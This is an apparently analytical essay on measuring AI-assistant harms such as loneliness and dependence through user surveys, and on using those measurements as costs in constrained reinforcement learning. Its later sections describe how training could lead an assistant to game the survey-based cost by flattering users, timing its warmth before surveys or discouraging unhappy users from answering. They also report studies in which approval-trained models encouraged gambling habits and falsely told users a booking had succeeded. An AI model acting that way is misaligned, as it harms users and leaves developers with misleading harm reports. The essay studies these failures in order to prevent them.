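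However, these scores cover only surveys that people answered. The "reluctant" users in the test are people who replied although the model predicted they would not, and they may differ from the people who did not reply. In the running example, a model could classify all 28,000 respondents correctly and still provide no information about the 9,000 harmed users who never answered.

In live experiments, the weighted model reduced the share of survey answers complaining of sexual content by 1.44% and of inappropriate content by 3.53%. Yu and colleagues also calculated a corrected rate for sexual content, weighting each answer by its inverse propensity. This rate fell by 3.9%, and they take the larger fall as further evidence that the method works. But the weights come from the same survey-submit model used in training, so if that model is wrong about who doesn't answer, the error affects both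 the training and the check.

The better evidence comes from reports and dislikes, which users can submit without receiving a survey. After TikTok launched the full system, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. But the full system also changed the main model's design, so these declines can't be attributed to weighting alone.

The method probably works better for survey questions about videos than for questions about loneliness. Many people see the same video, so other viewers' answers give some idea of what a viewer who did not answer thought of it. Only one person experiences a lonely user's week, so other people's answers are less useful for estimating how that user felt.

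### Do people in a worse state answer less?

If people's feelings had no effect on whether they answered, most of these problems would disappear. Some of the evidence is encouraging. Reiter and Schoedel sent 26,750 prompts to 592 adults in Germany, who answered 78.2% of them. The researchers then used 402 variables, including personality, recent mood, location and phone use, to try to predict which prompts people would miss.

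Their best model rated a random answered prompt as more likely to be answered than a random missed one 72% of the time. Most of its predictive power came from people's past answering habits, and without them the figure fell to 59%. People answered more often at home or at work and less often on trains. Leaving out mood, stress and people's view of their situation made almost no difference to how well the model predicted answering.

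In *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, Wichelhaus, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) sent 91 people starting psychotherapy ten prompts a day for a week. Participants answered 85% of them. Those who had reported more suicidal thoughts earlier were no more likely to miss a later prompt (P = 0.86), and the researchers concluded that the answers were probably missing at random.

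Neither study could observe how people felt when they missed a prompt. Both used an earlier answer instead, but moods can change a lot in a few hours. If someone feels fine at five o'clock but terrible at eight, and ignores the eight o'clock prompt, both studies would count them as feeling fine when they missed it.

The running example shows how easily this kind of test can fail. If last week's harm doesn't predict this week's, people who were harmed last week and people who weren't will both respond 28% of the time. The test then finds no difference, even though the survey still puts the share of people harmed at 3.6% instead of 10%. If 30% of last week's harmed users are harmed again, their response rate is 24%, compared with about 28% for everyone else, and a small study could miss a gap of that size.

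Both studies also left out many of the least responsive people. Reiter and Schoedel excluded anyone who answered fewer than 20% of their prompts. Wichelhaus and colleagues excluded 23 people who answered fewer than half, and did not recruit anyone in an acute suicidal crisis. These exclusions are reasonable for studying participants, but a developer most needs to know about nonparticipants.

A stronger test needs another source of information about the missed moments. In *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*, Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021) had 228 students wear an audio recorder for a week, and found very little connection between missing a survey prompt and what the recordings captured. This is the most reassuring result, although the students were relatively healthy and audio reveals company and conversation better than loneliness.

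Cho, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Within- and Between-Individual Compliance in Mobile Health*, analysed up to a year of daily surveys and smartwatch data from young adults. Their model showed no link between how energetic people felt and whether they reported it, but people missed more surveys on days when their measured physical activity was lower than usual.

In clinical groups, symptoms can make people more or less likely to answer. In *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, people missed 7.8% of their daily mood ratings during periods with symptoms, compared with 24.2% at other times. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* reports the opposite for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who were more likely to answer when their symptoms were minimal.

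Some people in distress never enter the data. Among the Spanish students studied by Portillo-Van Diest and colleagues, those who had attempted suicide in the previous year had about a quarter of the odds of joining the study. Students who had experienced sexual assault or rape in that year joined but answered about 20% fewer prompts. The researchers knew these histories from an earlier survey and could in principle weight the results to account for them. A developer of an AI assistant usually won't know users' histories and would need a very good reason to ask about them.

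The direction of the effect differs between groups, so a developer can't use a correction from another study. The developer needs to estimate the effect among its own users, separately for each harm.

### Users who leave

People who stop using the assistant are the hardest nonrespondents to account for. Users who no longer trust it can leave, and those who remain will probably include the ones who depend on it.

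Suppose 10,000 people start using an assistant. After a month, 1,000 have lost trust in it, 500 have become dependent, and 8,500 are fine. Then 800 of the distrustful users leave. Another 1,700 leave from the group who are fine, perhaps because they no longer need help. All the dependent users stay.

| | Before anyone leaves | Among remaining users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 10,000 | 7,500 |
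| Lost trust | 10% | 2.7% |
| Dependent | 5% | 6.7% |

Measured distrust has fallen by almost three-quarters and measured dependence has risen by a third, although nobody has regained trust or become dependent. A developer who limits each harm separately would mistakenly loosen the limit on distrust and tighten the one on dependence.

If the survey appears only in the app, weighting can't correct for people who have left, because they have no chance of responding and so there are no answers to weight. People who use the app less often are also less likely to receive the survey. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) describes an in-product survey meant to cover everyone active over six months. It sampled from people active in a given month, which made frequent users more likely to receive it. Only about 0.6% of people responded.

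The developer should define the survey population before counting responses. A population such as "everyone who used the assistant in January" still includes people who left in February, who would be missing from a list of this week's active users. But the developer shouldn't count every departure as harm, since some people leave because the assistant solved their problem.

### Asking the silent again

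The most direct remedy is to choose some nonrespondents at random and try much harder to reach them, such as by calling or paying them. In the running example, 9,000 of the 72,000 nonrespondents are harmed, or 12.5%. If the developer follows up with 1,000 randomly chosen nonrespondents and all of them answer, the estimate for the whole population is 28% × 3.6% + 72% × 12.5%, or 10%, with a margin of about 1.5 points.

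The follow-up sample has to be random. If the developer sends reminders to everyone and stops once it has 1,000 more answers, it mostly gets the people who were easiest to persuade. The developer also has to get answers from nearly everyone in the sample. If 60% of the unharmed people in it reply but only 30% of the harmed people do, the estimate falls to 5.8%. People may also be less candid with an interviewer than with an app. Cho and colleagues call direct follow-up ideal but often too expensive or impractical. A developer could reasonably do it every few months, but not every week.

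A cheaper approach is to vary how hard the developer tries to get answers and see who responds to the extra effort. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) develops a model of this kind for repeated requests. The model ranks people by how reluctant they are to answer and identifies those who answer one request but would have ignored another. Their answers give some idea of what more reluctant people would say.

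Suppose the developer offers a random half of users a small payment, which raises the response rate from 10% to 30% among harmed users and from 30% to 50% among the rest. Of the people who answer only because of the payment, 10% are harmed, compared with 3.6% of those who answer without one. If the people who still don't answer are harmed at the same rate as those the payment persuaded, 8.2% of all users are harmed. If the rate of harm instead keeps rising linearly with reluctance to answer, the figure is 13.2%. The true share, 10%, lies between these estimates. Both are well over budget, so the developer can tell that the assistant has failed without knowing which assumption is right.

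### Bounds and models for what remains unknown

Worst-case bounds need no assumptions about why people don't answer. The true share of users harmed is 1% if none of the nonrespondents are harmed and 73% if all of them are. The range is always as wide as the nonresponse rate, so the developer can use these bounds to prove that an assistant meets a 5% harm budget only if at least 95% of users answer. With a response rate of 0.6%, the range is 99.4 percentage points wide.

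A developer can narrow the range by limiting how different the response rates could plausibly be. Let s be the share of respondents who are harmed, and k the response rate of harmed users divided by that of the others. The true share is then s / (s + k(1 − s)). For s = 3.6%, the results are:

| How often harmed users answer, compared with others | True share harmed |
|---|---|
| Twice as often | 1.8% |
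| Equally often | 3.6% |
| 70% as often | 5.0% |
| Half as often | 6.9% |
| A third as often | 10.0% |

The claim that the assistant is within budget therefore depends on harmed users answering at least 70% as often as everyone else. People can debate that assumption, and the developer can check it with a follow-up sample. *A Case Study of Nonresponse Bias Analysis In Educational Assessment Surveys* (2021) takes a similar approach, recalculating its averages under different assumptions about why data are missing. The developer could also keep using the k from one follow-up until the next, but only while the assistant isn't changing who answers.

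Selection models try to estimate the relationship between harm and nonresponse from the survey itself. They use two linked equations, one for a person's answer and one for their willingness to respond, and estimate how closely answers and willingness are related. This requires some measure of how reluctant the respondents were. Lafférs (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, uses respondents' ratings of the interview, assuming that people who disliked it are more like the people who refused. For one question in an American election survey, the estimated correlation between answers and willingness was about 0.14, and the correction changed the results only modestly.

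A developer could use the number of reminders each person needed instead, but the model would still be extrapolating from reluctant respondents to people who never answer. Cho and colleagues tried two plausible versions of their missing-data model on the same data, and physical activity predicted more energy the next day in only one of them. Auerbach's estimate also depends on a strong assumption, that dissatisfied employees remain about twice as likely to answer throughout the survey. When Auerbach let that ratio change every few days, the model produced unrealistic results. Selection models are more useful for testing how sensitive an estimate is to its assumptions than for producing the number that updates λ.

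The developer has to e-mail a separate survey to people who have left. It should ask about the period when they used the assistant, and should distinguish "I no longer needed it" from "I no longer trusted it". In the example above, 800 of the 2,500 former users had lost trust. Adding them to the 200 distrustful users who stayed gives the true figure of 10%. This works only if the replies represent the former users, and people who left angry may be unusually likely or unlikely to reply. The developer therefore needs to follow up with nonrespondents here too.

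Some former users will have deleted their accounts or refused further contact, and the developer should respect that. If 300 of the original 10,000 users cannot be contacted, they leave 3 percentage points of uncertainty that analysis cannot remove, which is a lot when the whole budget is 5%.

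## Feeding sparse answers into constrained training

Suppose a user receives 400 replies from an assistant in March and answers one question about loneliness at the end of the month. The developer combines that answer with thousands of others to estimate the average cost and update the multiplier λ. The developer also uses the answer to update the policy, but it gives very little information about which of the 400 replies to make less likely. Both uses depend on what the developer adds up over time.

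### Levels and changes

Suppose a user's loneliness rises by one point in the first of ten weeks and stays there. If each week's cost is the number of points above the user's starting level, the total is 10. If each week's cost is the change since the week before, the total is 1, because the nine later weeks add nothing.

The sum of levels represents the loneliness the person lived through, including how long it lasted. The sum of changes represents only how much worse off they were at the end, because everything in between cancels:

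Σ (U_t − U_{t−1}) = U_T − U_0

If this user recovers in the tenth week, the changes add up to zero despite nine bad weeks. Levels are therefore better for loneliness, which hurts for as long as it lasts. Changes suit a harm that the developer regards as a single loss, such as when one terrible answer destroys a user's trust. The weekly check-in already uses levels, since it adds a cost of 1 for every week a user is harmed.

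A developer might count only changes for the worse, so that a recovery can't cancel earlier harm. But random error then adds to the cost. If each report has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, a user whose loneliness never changes will still appear to get worse about half the time. This adds an average of 0.56 points of cost a week, or 5.6 over ten weeks. Using levels causes a milder version of this problem, because an error in the first report affects every later comparison with it, but those errors average out across many users.

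Choosing between levels and changes also affects which replies training penalizes, because reinforcement learning assigns each reply the costs that come after it. With levels, the first week's replies are assigned all ten points and the tenth week's only one, while with changes, only the first week's replies are assigned any cost.

### From one answer to hundreds of replies

The simplest method is to divide the cost from a monthly report equally among the 400 replies. This is useless for one user, because a recipe gets the same cost as a reply that talked the user out of calling a friend. Across thousands of users, however, some kinds of reply will appear more often in months when users were harmed, and a cost model can learn to recognise them.

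Chirra and colleagues developed the method that later work builds on. Their evaluator watches a whole run, then labels each segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe. This product becomes tiny in long segments, which makes training unstable. For example, if each of 400 replies is 99% likely to be safe, the product is only 1.8%. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. A step gets a cost of 1 if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

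With enough data, this learned cost is at least as high as the true cost. An unsafe step always makes its segment unsafe, so the classifier never classifies it as safe, though it may also assign a cost to harmless steps that often occur nearby. A policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit therefore keeps the true cost within it too.

That guarantee doesn't hold for loneliness, because the same reply can harm one user and help another. Harmed users are also rare. If 5% of users are harmed, a yes/no cost stays at zero until a kind of reply appears 19 times as often in a harmed user's month as in an unharmed user's. A kind that appears three times as often would be a striking finding, but it would still get no cost. The developer could use the classifier's probabilities instead, but would then lose the guarantee.

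*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) requires only a judgment of whether each whole run was acceptable, so the limit on cumulative cost can be unknown. Its model estimates the probability that a run is still acceptable, and each step multiplies this probability by a factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the factors for the four weeks of March are 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97. The predicted chance that the month was acceptable is their product, 56%. The third week accounts for most of the drop, so training assigns most of the cost to that week's replies.

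This suits a survey well, because users can decide what was acceptable and the developer needs no scale. But the method treats a violation as permanent, and people recover from loneliness. The developer could ask whether things became unacceptable at any point in the month, since later events can't change that answer, but then the cost wouldn't reflect how long the harm lasted. Low and colleagues also warn that the factors are stand-ins useful for control and don't necessarily recover the true cost of each step. Their main tests used 12 simulated control tasks, where new runs are quick, while a developer surveying people has to wait a month for each batch of labels.

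Both methods need fewer labels because they ask only about selected runs, either those that show new kinds of behaviour or those where the model is uncertain. A developer could choose which users to survey in the same way, but the answers would no longer represent all users. Those answers can help train the cost model, but setting λ still requires a random sample.

A policy can also be trained without a cost model. Gong and colleagues train it directly on people's preferences and on safe/unsafe labels, making the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely. In simulated control tasks, this outperformed methods that had the true rewards and costs. The method avoids errors from a separate cost model, but a label for a whole month would still affect every reply in that month.

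### Randomising what the assistant does

None of these methods distinguishes the causes of harm from things that are only correlated with it. If lonely people talk to the assistant more, as may have happened in OpenAI's trial with MIT, a cost model trained on whole histories could assign a high cost to long conversations. Training would then make the assistant curt with lonely users, including those who have nobody else to talk to.

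The developer could avoid this mistake by randomly giving half the users a version that reassures freely and the other half a version that reassures less. Suppose 10,000 people in each group answer, and 6% of the first group and 5% of the second are harmed. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. If people in the first group each received 40 extra reassuring replies that month, the developer could assign each extra reply a cost of 0.01 / 40, or 0.00025.

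This calculation assumes that every reassuring reply does the same amount of harm, and that the same kinds of users answer the survey under both versions. It also estimates the harm from a kind of behaviour, not from any particular reply. But the developer can randomise several behaviours independently in the same users, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth, topic and memory, and test them all with one survey.

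A third option is to measure a single cost for the whole policy. The developer tests a few complete versions, such as the five steering strengths in the Kirk trial, and picks the most useful one that stays within the cost limit. This avoids assigning costs to individual replies, but a month of surveys is enough to compare only a few versions, whereas ordinary training makes many small changes to a model.

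It is probably most sensible to combine three methods. Randomised comparisons can show which behaviours cause harm, a cost model can find those behaviours in individual replies, and a survey of all users can set λ. The survey then also acts as a check on the cost model, whose mistakes the model being trained may otherwise learn to exploit.

### How well a model can predict the answers

At the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform reported that its models' predictions of survey answers about individual items typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, though it could be higher in some cases. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for 4% of the variation in answers.

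To see what this would mean for a cost model, suppose 5% of users are harmed and the developer flags the 5% with the highest predicted risk. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, about 10% of the flagged users are harmed, which is twice the rate for users in general. The model still misses about 90% of the harmed users.

Predictions about assistants may be better. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to imitate users and to rate an assistant's replies from the user's point of view. In 909 conversations about maths tutoring or writing documents, the models' ratings correlated with those of real people at between 0.38 and 0.40, depending on the model's size. But people were rating the assistant's performance, and most of the evidence for that is in the transcript. Predicting whether someone will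 feel lonely in three weeks is harder, and there seems to be no published correlation for it.

Naous and colleagues also used a simulator's ratings as a reward. A small assistant trained this way met 41% of the requirements on a set of test tasks, compared with 29% before training. Weak predictions can therefore be useful as a reward, which only has to rank better replies above worse ones. When training has to keep a cost below a limit, the cost's numerical value also has to be right.

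Feedback that users give during conversations could fill the gaps between surveys, but it is hard to use. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that such feedback is common in longer chats, but their best automatic detector found only 36% of the feedback that human annotators had marked in complete conversations. Praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for complying with requests they should have refused. Training on the content of complaints improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Feedback about an answer, such as a complaint that a chart lacks an axis label, also doesn't measure loneliness.

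### How many people must answer

The effects developers hope to measure are also small. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had used the changed feed for six months and those who had not.

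The number of answers needed in each group to detect a difference of δ standard deviations is about

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the survey an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For δ = 0.05, n is about 6,300. If 20% of people respond, the developer has to invite about 31,000 people for each version, or 63,000 to compare two. Halving the effect to 0.025 quadruples the required responses and invitations.

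Comparing each person with their own earlier answer can reduce the number of people needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, about 3,200 people per version are enough, but each of them has to answer twice. A cutoff increases the number of answers needed, and detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations from yes/no answers around a 5% cutoff takes about 27,000 per version. The developer therefore needs far fewer surveys if it collects answers on a full scale, even if the budget uses a cutoff.

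Evidence from feeds may not apply to assistants. A feed reorders posts that other people wrote, while an assistant writes every reply and can respond to the user's private worries, so its effects could be larger. In the Kirk trial, however, the assistant's warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health after a month, which is consistent with the platforms' experience with broad measures.

Narrower questions are more promising. One platform at the workshop said that "a narrow scope works." It could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but had difficulty increasing teenagers' general wellbeing. If answers about separation distress have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 6-point difference in the Kirk trial is 0.2 standard deviations, and about 400 answers per version would be enough to detect it. A developer who can survey only a few thousand people should therefore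 set the budget on attachment or dependence and use general wellbeing as an occasional check.

### What bias does to the limit

Suppose a survey understates the share of harmed users by b. Training reduces the reported share until it reaches the limit d, so the true share can settle at d + b. With a limit of 5% and an understatement of 3 percentage points, the assistant can harm 8% of its users without λ rising, because the reported share is only 5%.

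The understatement may also grow with the harm. If harmed users answer a third as often as the others, a reported harm rate of 5% means 13.6% of users are harmed. A developer who knew the exact bias could lower the limit to compensate, but the bias comes mostly from people who didn't answer, and training may change which people those are.

An overstatement does the opposite, and if it exceeds the limit by itself, λ keeps rising however well the assistant behaves.

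### What random noise does

Random survey errors don't cancel out over many rounds of training, because λ can't fall below zero. Suppose 4% of users are harmed every month and the limit is 5%, but the survey estimates alternate between 6% and 2%. With a step size of 2, the first survey raises λ from 0 to 0.02. The second would lower it to −0.04, so it stops at 0. As this repeats, λ averages 0.01 even though the assistant is always within the limit. With a step size of 50, the average is 0.25.

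Besides reducing usefulness, noise restores some of the pressure to improve survey answers that a slack budget is supposed to remove. Larger samples, smaller steps and averaging over several surveys all reduce this pressure, but the last two also slow the response to real harm.

Noise can also make a harmful policy look acceptable. Suppose a developer tests five versions that each harm 6% of users, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point. There is a 58% chance that at least one estimate will fall below 5%, and the lowest of the five will be 4.8% on average. A developer who picks the version with the lowest estimate is selecting on noise, because all five versions are equally harmful.

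Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem during training. Whenever λ is above zero, training pushes the policy toward actions with a low estimated cost, so it favours those whose cost the model underestimates. Errors that average zero before this selection therefore lean toward underestimation among the actions the policy chooses. In their simulated tasks, a standard method badly underestimated its costs and exceeded its cost limits. They also point out that a small error near the limit can move λ in the wrong direction, which makes errors in cost estimates more harmful than errors in reward estimates.

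The problem is worse for methods that learn from data collected under earlier policies. Any method that uses monthly surveys must do this, because training may already have changed the assistant by the time a user reports on the past month.

### Using an upper confidence limit as the cost

Wu and colleagues deliberately overestimate the cost. They train several cost models on the same data from different starting points, then use the average of the predictions plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The cost is higher where the predictions differ more, so the policy avoids behaviour on which there is little data.

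A developer can do the same with the survey estimate that updates λ:

upper limit = Ĵ_C + 1.645 × standard error

If the only error is random sampling, the true share is below this number about 95% of the time. The assistant passes when the upper limit, instead of the estimate itself, is at or below 5%. How low the estimate has to be depends on the number of answers:

| Answers | Highest estimate that passes a 5% budget |
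|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.65% |

This caution makes the assistant less useful. With 200 answers, the assistant has to behave as if the budget were 3%, so training rejects more useful versions that actually harm 4% of users. The margin also discourages new kinds of behaviour, because nobody has collected answers about them yet.

Wu and colleagues add a term that keeps the policy from swinging around the limit, in order to recover some of the lost reward. The policy then collects more data about the behaviour it is likely to settle on, the models' predictions start to converge, and the margin shrinks. They also tested the method on a real advertising system that could not update its policy during long periods of data collection. A developer waiting for a monthly survey is in a similar position. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained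 MDPs* (2021) likewise tightens the limit at first and relaxes it as learning proceeds.

An upper confidence limit protects against having too few answers, but not against biased ones. If lonely users never respond, several cost models trained on the same respondents will give similar, wrong estimates. A larger sample then makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the safety margin without reducing the bias.

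### The price of not seeing the state

Even a perfect estimate of the average wouldn't show the assistant which user is lonely today. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of missing information in a small simulation. An agent must cross a 49-square grid to reach a goal while limiting its expected visits to unsafe squares. It can't see where it is and receives only a rough, sometimes false signal, such as "safe" or "near a hazard".

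With this limited information, the best policy found earned a reward of 3.426, about 18% less than the 4.162 earned by an agent that could see its position under the same cost limit. The agent with limited information tended to keep to the edges of the grid, where a mistake was less dangerous. An assistant that can't tell lonely users from contented ones might similarly become reserved with everyone.

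Without the cost limit, the cost of the agent that couldn't see its position nearly doubled, and it still earned less (3.898) than the agent that could see its position and obeyed the limit. If assistants are at all similar, better information about users could help more than a looser cost limit. That gives developers a reason to ask users directly, but also a commercial reason to collect more private data than many users would want.

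Agents with more memory exceeded the cost limit by less. After 10,000 rounds of training, an agent that used only the current signal exceeded the limit by 0.682, while one that also used the previous four signals and actions exceeded it by 0.237. Zaccaria and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the memory gets longer, provided that old evidence gradually stops mattering. But for any fixed length of memory, their guarantee leaves some error that more data can't remove. Their bound on the violation also grows linearly with errors in the estimated cost.

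The 18% figure doesn't predict results for assistants, because a 49-square grid has little in common with a conversation. The simulation was also easier in one respect, because the training method received the true cost at each step. A developer using surveys has to estimate both the cost and the state.

### Averages that hide concentrated harm

An average can stay low while a few people suffer badly. Suppose one version of an assistant raises every user's loneliness score by half a point, and another raises it by 10 points for 5% of users and leaves the rest unaffected. The average increase is half a point in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about ranking, that what looks like a 1% change for all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

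The budget in the weekly check-in has a similar weakness over time. Suppose two assistants each harm 5% of users a week. The first harms a new random 5% every week, while the second harms the same people each time. Over four weeks, they look like this:

| Measure | New people each week | Same people each week |
|---|---|---|
| Share harmed in a week | 5% | 5% |
| Average harmed weeks per user | 0.2 | 0.2 |
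| Average harmed weeks among the worst-off 5% | 1.3 | 4 |
| Share harmed in at least three weeks | 0.05% | 5% |

A limit on either of the first two measures treats the assistants as equal. A tail budget, which limits the average cost among the worst-off users, such as the worst 5%, would distinguish between the assistants. YouTube has tried something similar in its recommendations, where researchers aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" videos seen by the 5% of users most exposed to them.

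A budget can also apply to each user's total. The developer can cap the share of users who exceed a personal limit, since requiring that nobody ever be harmed is hopeless. If at most 1% of users may be harmed in three or more weeks out of four, the first assistant would pass and the second would fail. Low and colleagues use this kind of constraint when they require at least 90% of runs to be acceptable.

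These budgets reflect harm better than an average does, but they need better data. The developer has to survey the same people repeatedly, and the worst-off may be the least likely to keep answering. Random error also matters more in the tail. If half the variance in scores is random error, the true scores of the worst-scoring 5% are on average only half as far from the mean as their measured scores.

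Careless answers can use up almost all of a strict budget. If 3% of users tap "yes" or "no" at random every week, nearly a third of those users will report harm in at least three weeks out of four. Even if no one has been harmed, this adds about 0.9% of all users to the count, when the budget allows only 1%.

A less demanding compromise is to set separate budgets for a few groups chosen in advance, such as heavy users and people who were lonely when they joined, each with its own multiplier. This keeps contented users' answers from masking harm to a vulnerable group, but it splits the sample. Dividing 10,000 answers among ten equal groups widens the margin of error around a 5% share from about ±0.4 percentage points to about ±1.4 for each group, so some multipliers will rise by chance. A developer can probably use at most two or three groups, which should be the ones in which earlier trials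 found the most harm.

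## How the assistant can change the answers it is scored on

Weighting, calibration questions and follow-up samples all depend on a survey's errors staying roughly constant while the developer measures them. Once the developer uses the survey in training, the assistant may change those errors by influencing what people answer or who answers.

### Five ways for reported harm to fall

Suppose reported harm in the weekly check-in falls from 8% to 5% after a few months of training. Any of these changes could explain it:

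| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| The person is better off | The assistant encourages a user to call an old friend, and they start meeting again |
| The person gives a kinder answer | The assistant keeps telling a user how much happier they seem |
| The person's standards have moved | A user who sees nobody comes to regard that as normal |
| The survey arrives at a better moment | The assistant is at its warmest just before the Sunday check-in |
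| The unhappy stop answering | Disappointed users start ignoring anything the company sends |

The developer wants only the first, but all five can produce the same set of returned surveys.

The last of these lowers measured harm without changing anyone's answer. In the earlier example of 100,000 users, 10% were harmed. Of the harmed users, 10% responded, compared with 30% of the others, so measured harm was 3.6%. If the harmed users' response rate falls to 5%, the developer receives 500 reports of harm instead of 1,000, and the same 27,000 answers from everyone else. Measured harm falls to 1.8%, although the assistant harms as many people as before. The overall response rate falls only from 28% to 27.5%, which would look like ordinary variation.

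Near the limit, an even smaller change in the response rate is enough. If 15% of harmed users answer, measured harm is 5.3%, which is over the assistant's 5% budget. If 14% answer, measured harm is 4.9%, so the assistant is within budget because 100 people out of 28,500 didn't reply. An assistant could cause this by answering every complaint with "you can always tell me directly", which leaves users feeling that they have already given their feedback.

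It is sometimes hard to tell whether a user is better off or has only changed their standards. A good therapist also changes how people judge their own lives, and someone who stops dreading an evening alone may really be less lonely, even with no new friends. The survey answer can't show which has happened, so the developer needs other evidence, such as whether the user has also stopped seeing people.

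### Why training would find the wrong routes

The argument that training will encourage influence on reports has four premises:

1. Some replies lower reported harm without lowering actual harm.
2. The developer calculates the measured cost only from the answers that arrive.
3. While the multiplier λ is above zero, training makes behaviour more likely if a lower measured cost tends to follow it.
4. Among the behaviours the model tries, some influence the reports at a smaller loss of usefulness than it would take to reduce the harm.

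None of these requires the model to intend anything, or even to have any information about the survey. The model's replies vary, and training reinforces the ones that precede better answers, whatever the reason for the improvement. Suppose λ is 1 and training compares three versions of an assistant:

| Version | Usefulness | Actual harm | Reported harm | Usefulness minus reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
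| Current | 0.700 | 8% | 8% | 0.620 |
| Encourages users to see friends | 0.695 | 7% | 7% | 0.625 |
| Tells users how well they are doing | 0.700 | 8% | 6% | 0.640 |

Training favours the third version, which helps nobody.

Researchers analyse such problems with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. For the survey, the arrows form three chains:

replies → underlying state → answers → measured cost

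replies → way of answering → answers → measured cost

replies → who answers → measured cost

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) examines when an agent would gain by influencing some variable X as a means to a better score. It proves that a causal diagram allows such an incentive only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through X to its score. Its example is a recommender system rewarded for clicks. Posts affect a user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more emotional and therefore more predictable. Who answers the survey and how they answer both lie on chains of this kind.

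Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between an agent distorting the information that goes into its scoring rule and an agent distorting the feedback that trains the rule, which they call feedback tampering. Survey answers go into the estimate that updates λ, so flattery that improves them distorts an input. If the developer also uses those answers to train a cost model, the flattery becomes feedback tampering too, and the cost model may learn to assign flattery a low cost with every user, including those who never answered a survey.

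These diagrams can rule out an incentive, but they can't prove that one exists or show how strong it would be. The first three premises describe the set-up, but the fourth is a claim about what happens in practice. One reason to doubt it is that a single monthly answer gives little information about any of the 400 replies before it, so the assistant may not learn a subtle trick through training. But this weak signal would also make real improvements hard to learn.

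Removing one of the chains doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable can stand in for it. For example, an assistant trained never to mention the survey could still end every chat with praise. The assistant can also influence answers as a side effect. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), removing a simulated recommender's incentive to change its users' tastes reduced the drift in those tastes but didn't stop it. Tastes changed faster when users saw the same topic more often, which happened whenever the recommender was accurate.

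### Asking someone the assistant has already changed

By the time a user answers a survey at the end of March, a month of using the assistant may have changed how they answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this situation. It adds a variable θ for everything about a person that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the same event can get different scores under different values of θ.

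In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the first exposure, which earns −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure earns +100. Over two steps the system breaks even. Over three or more, it scores highest by influencing him, so a system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives along the way will turn him into someone who gives higher ratings.

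Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy π_noop that does nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

A system influences a person if the person's judgements develop differently from how they would have without it. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective has this effect. A good teacher also influences people in this sense, so meeting the definition does not settle whether the influence is acceptable.

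In a survey about the past month, people judge the whole month by their current views. The usual argument for this is that people understand their experiences better afterwards. Carroll and colleagues reply that it gives the system "carte blanche" to influence people, because their earlier judgements no longer count. In Bob's case, manipulating him becomes optimal even over a single step.

Relying on the person's original judgement can also cause problems. If a therapy chatbot's user at first approves of an unhealthy way of thinking, a system trained on that judgement will keep encouraging it, even if the user would later have questioned it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only option left. Their examples are tiny and assume the developer knows exactly how people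 change, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often.

Shortening the period over which training adds up the scores would remove influence that takes weeks to work, but not quick tricks such as clickbait. However, loneliness and dependence develop slowly, so survey-based costs need a long period. Counting a month's cost gives the assistant a month in which influencing the user can improve its score.

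### What a model learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that trained language models to maximise users' approval. The experiments used four settings where harmful or dishonest replies could earn good ratings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total.

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
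|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Wants a booking, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
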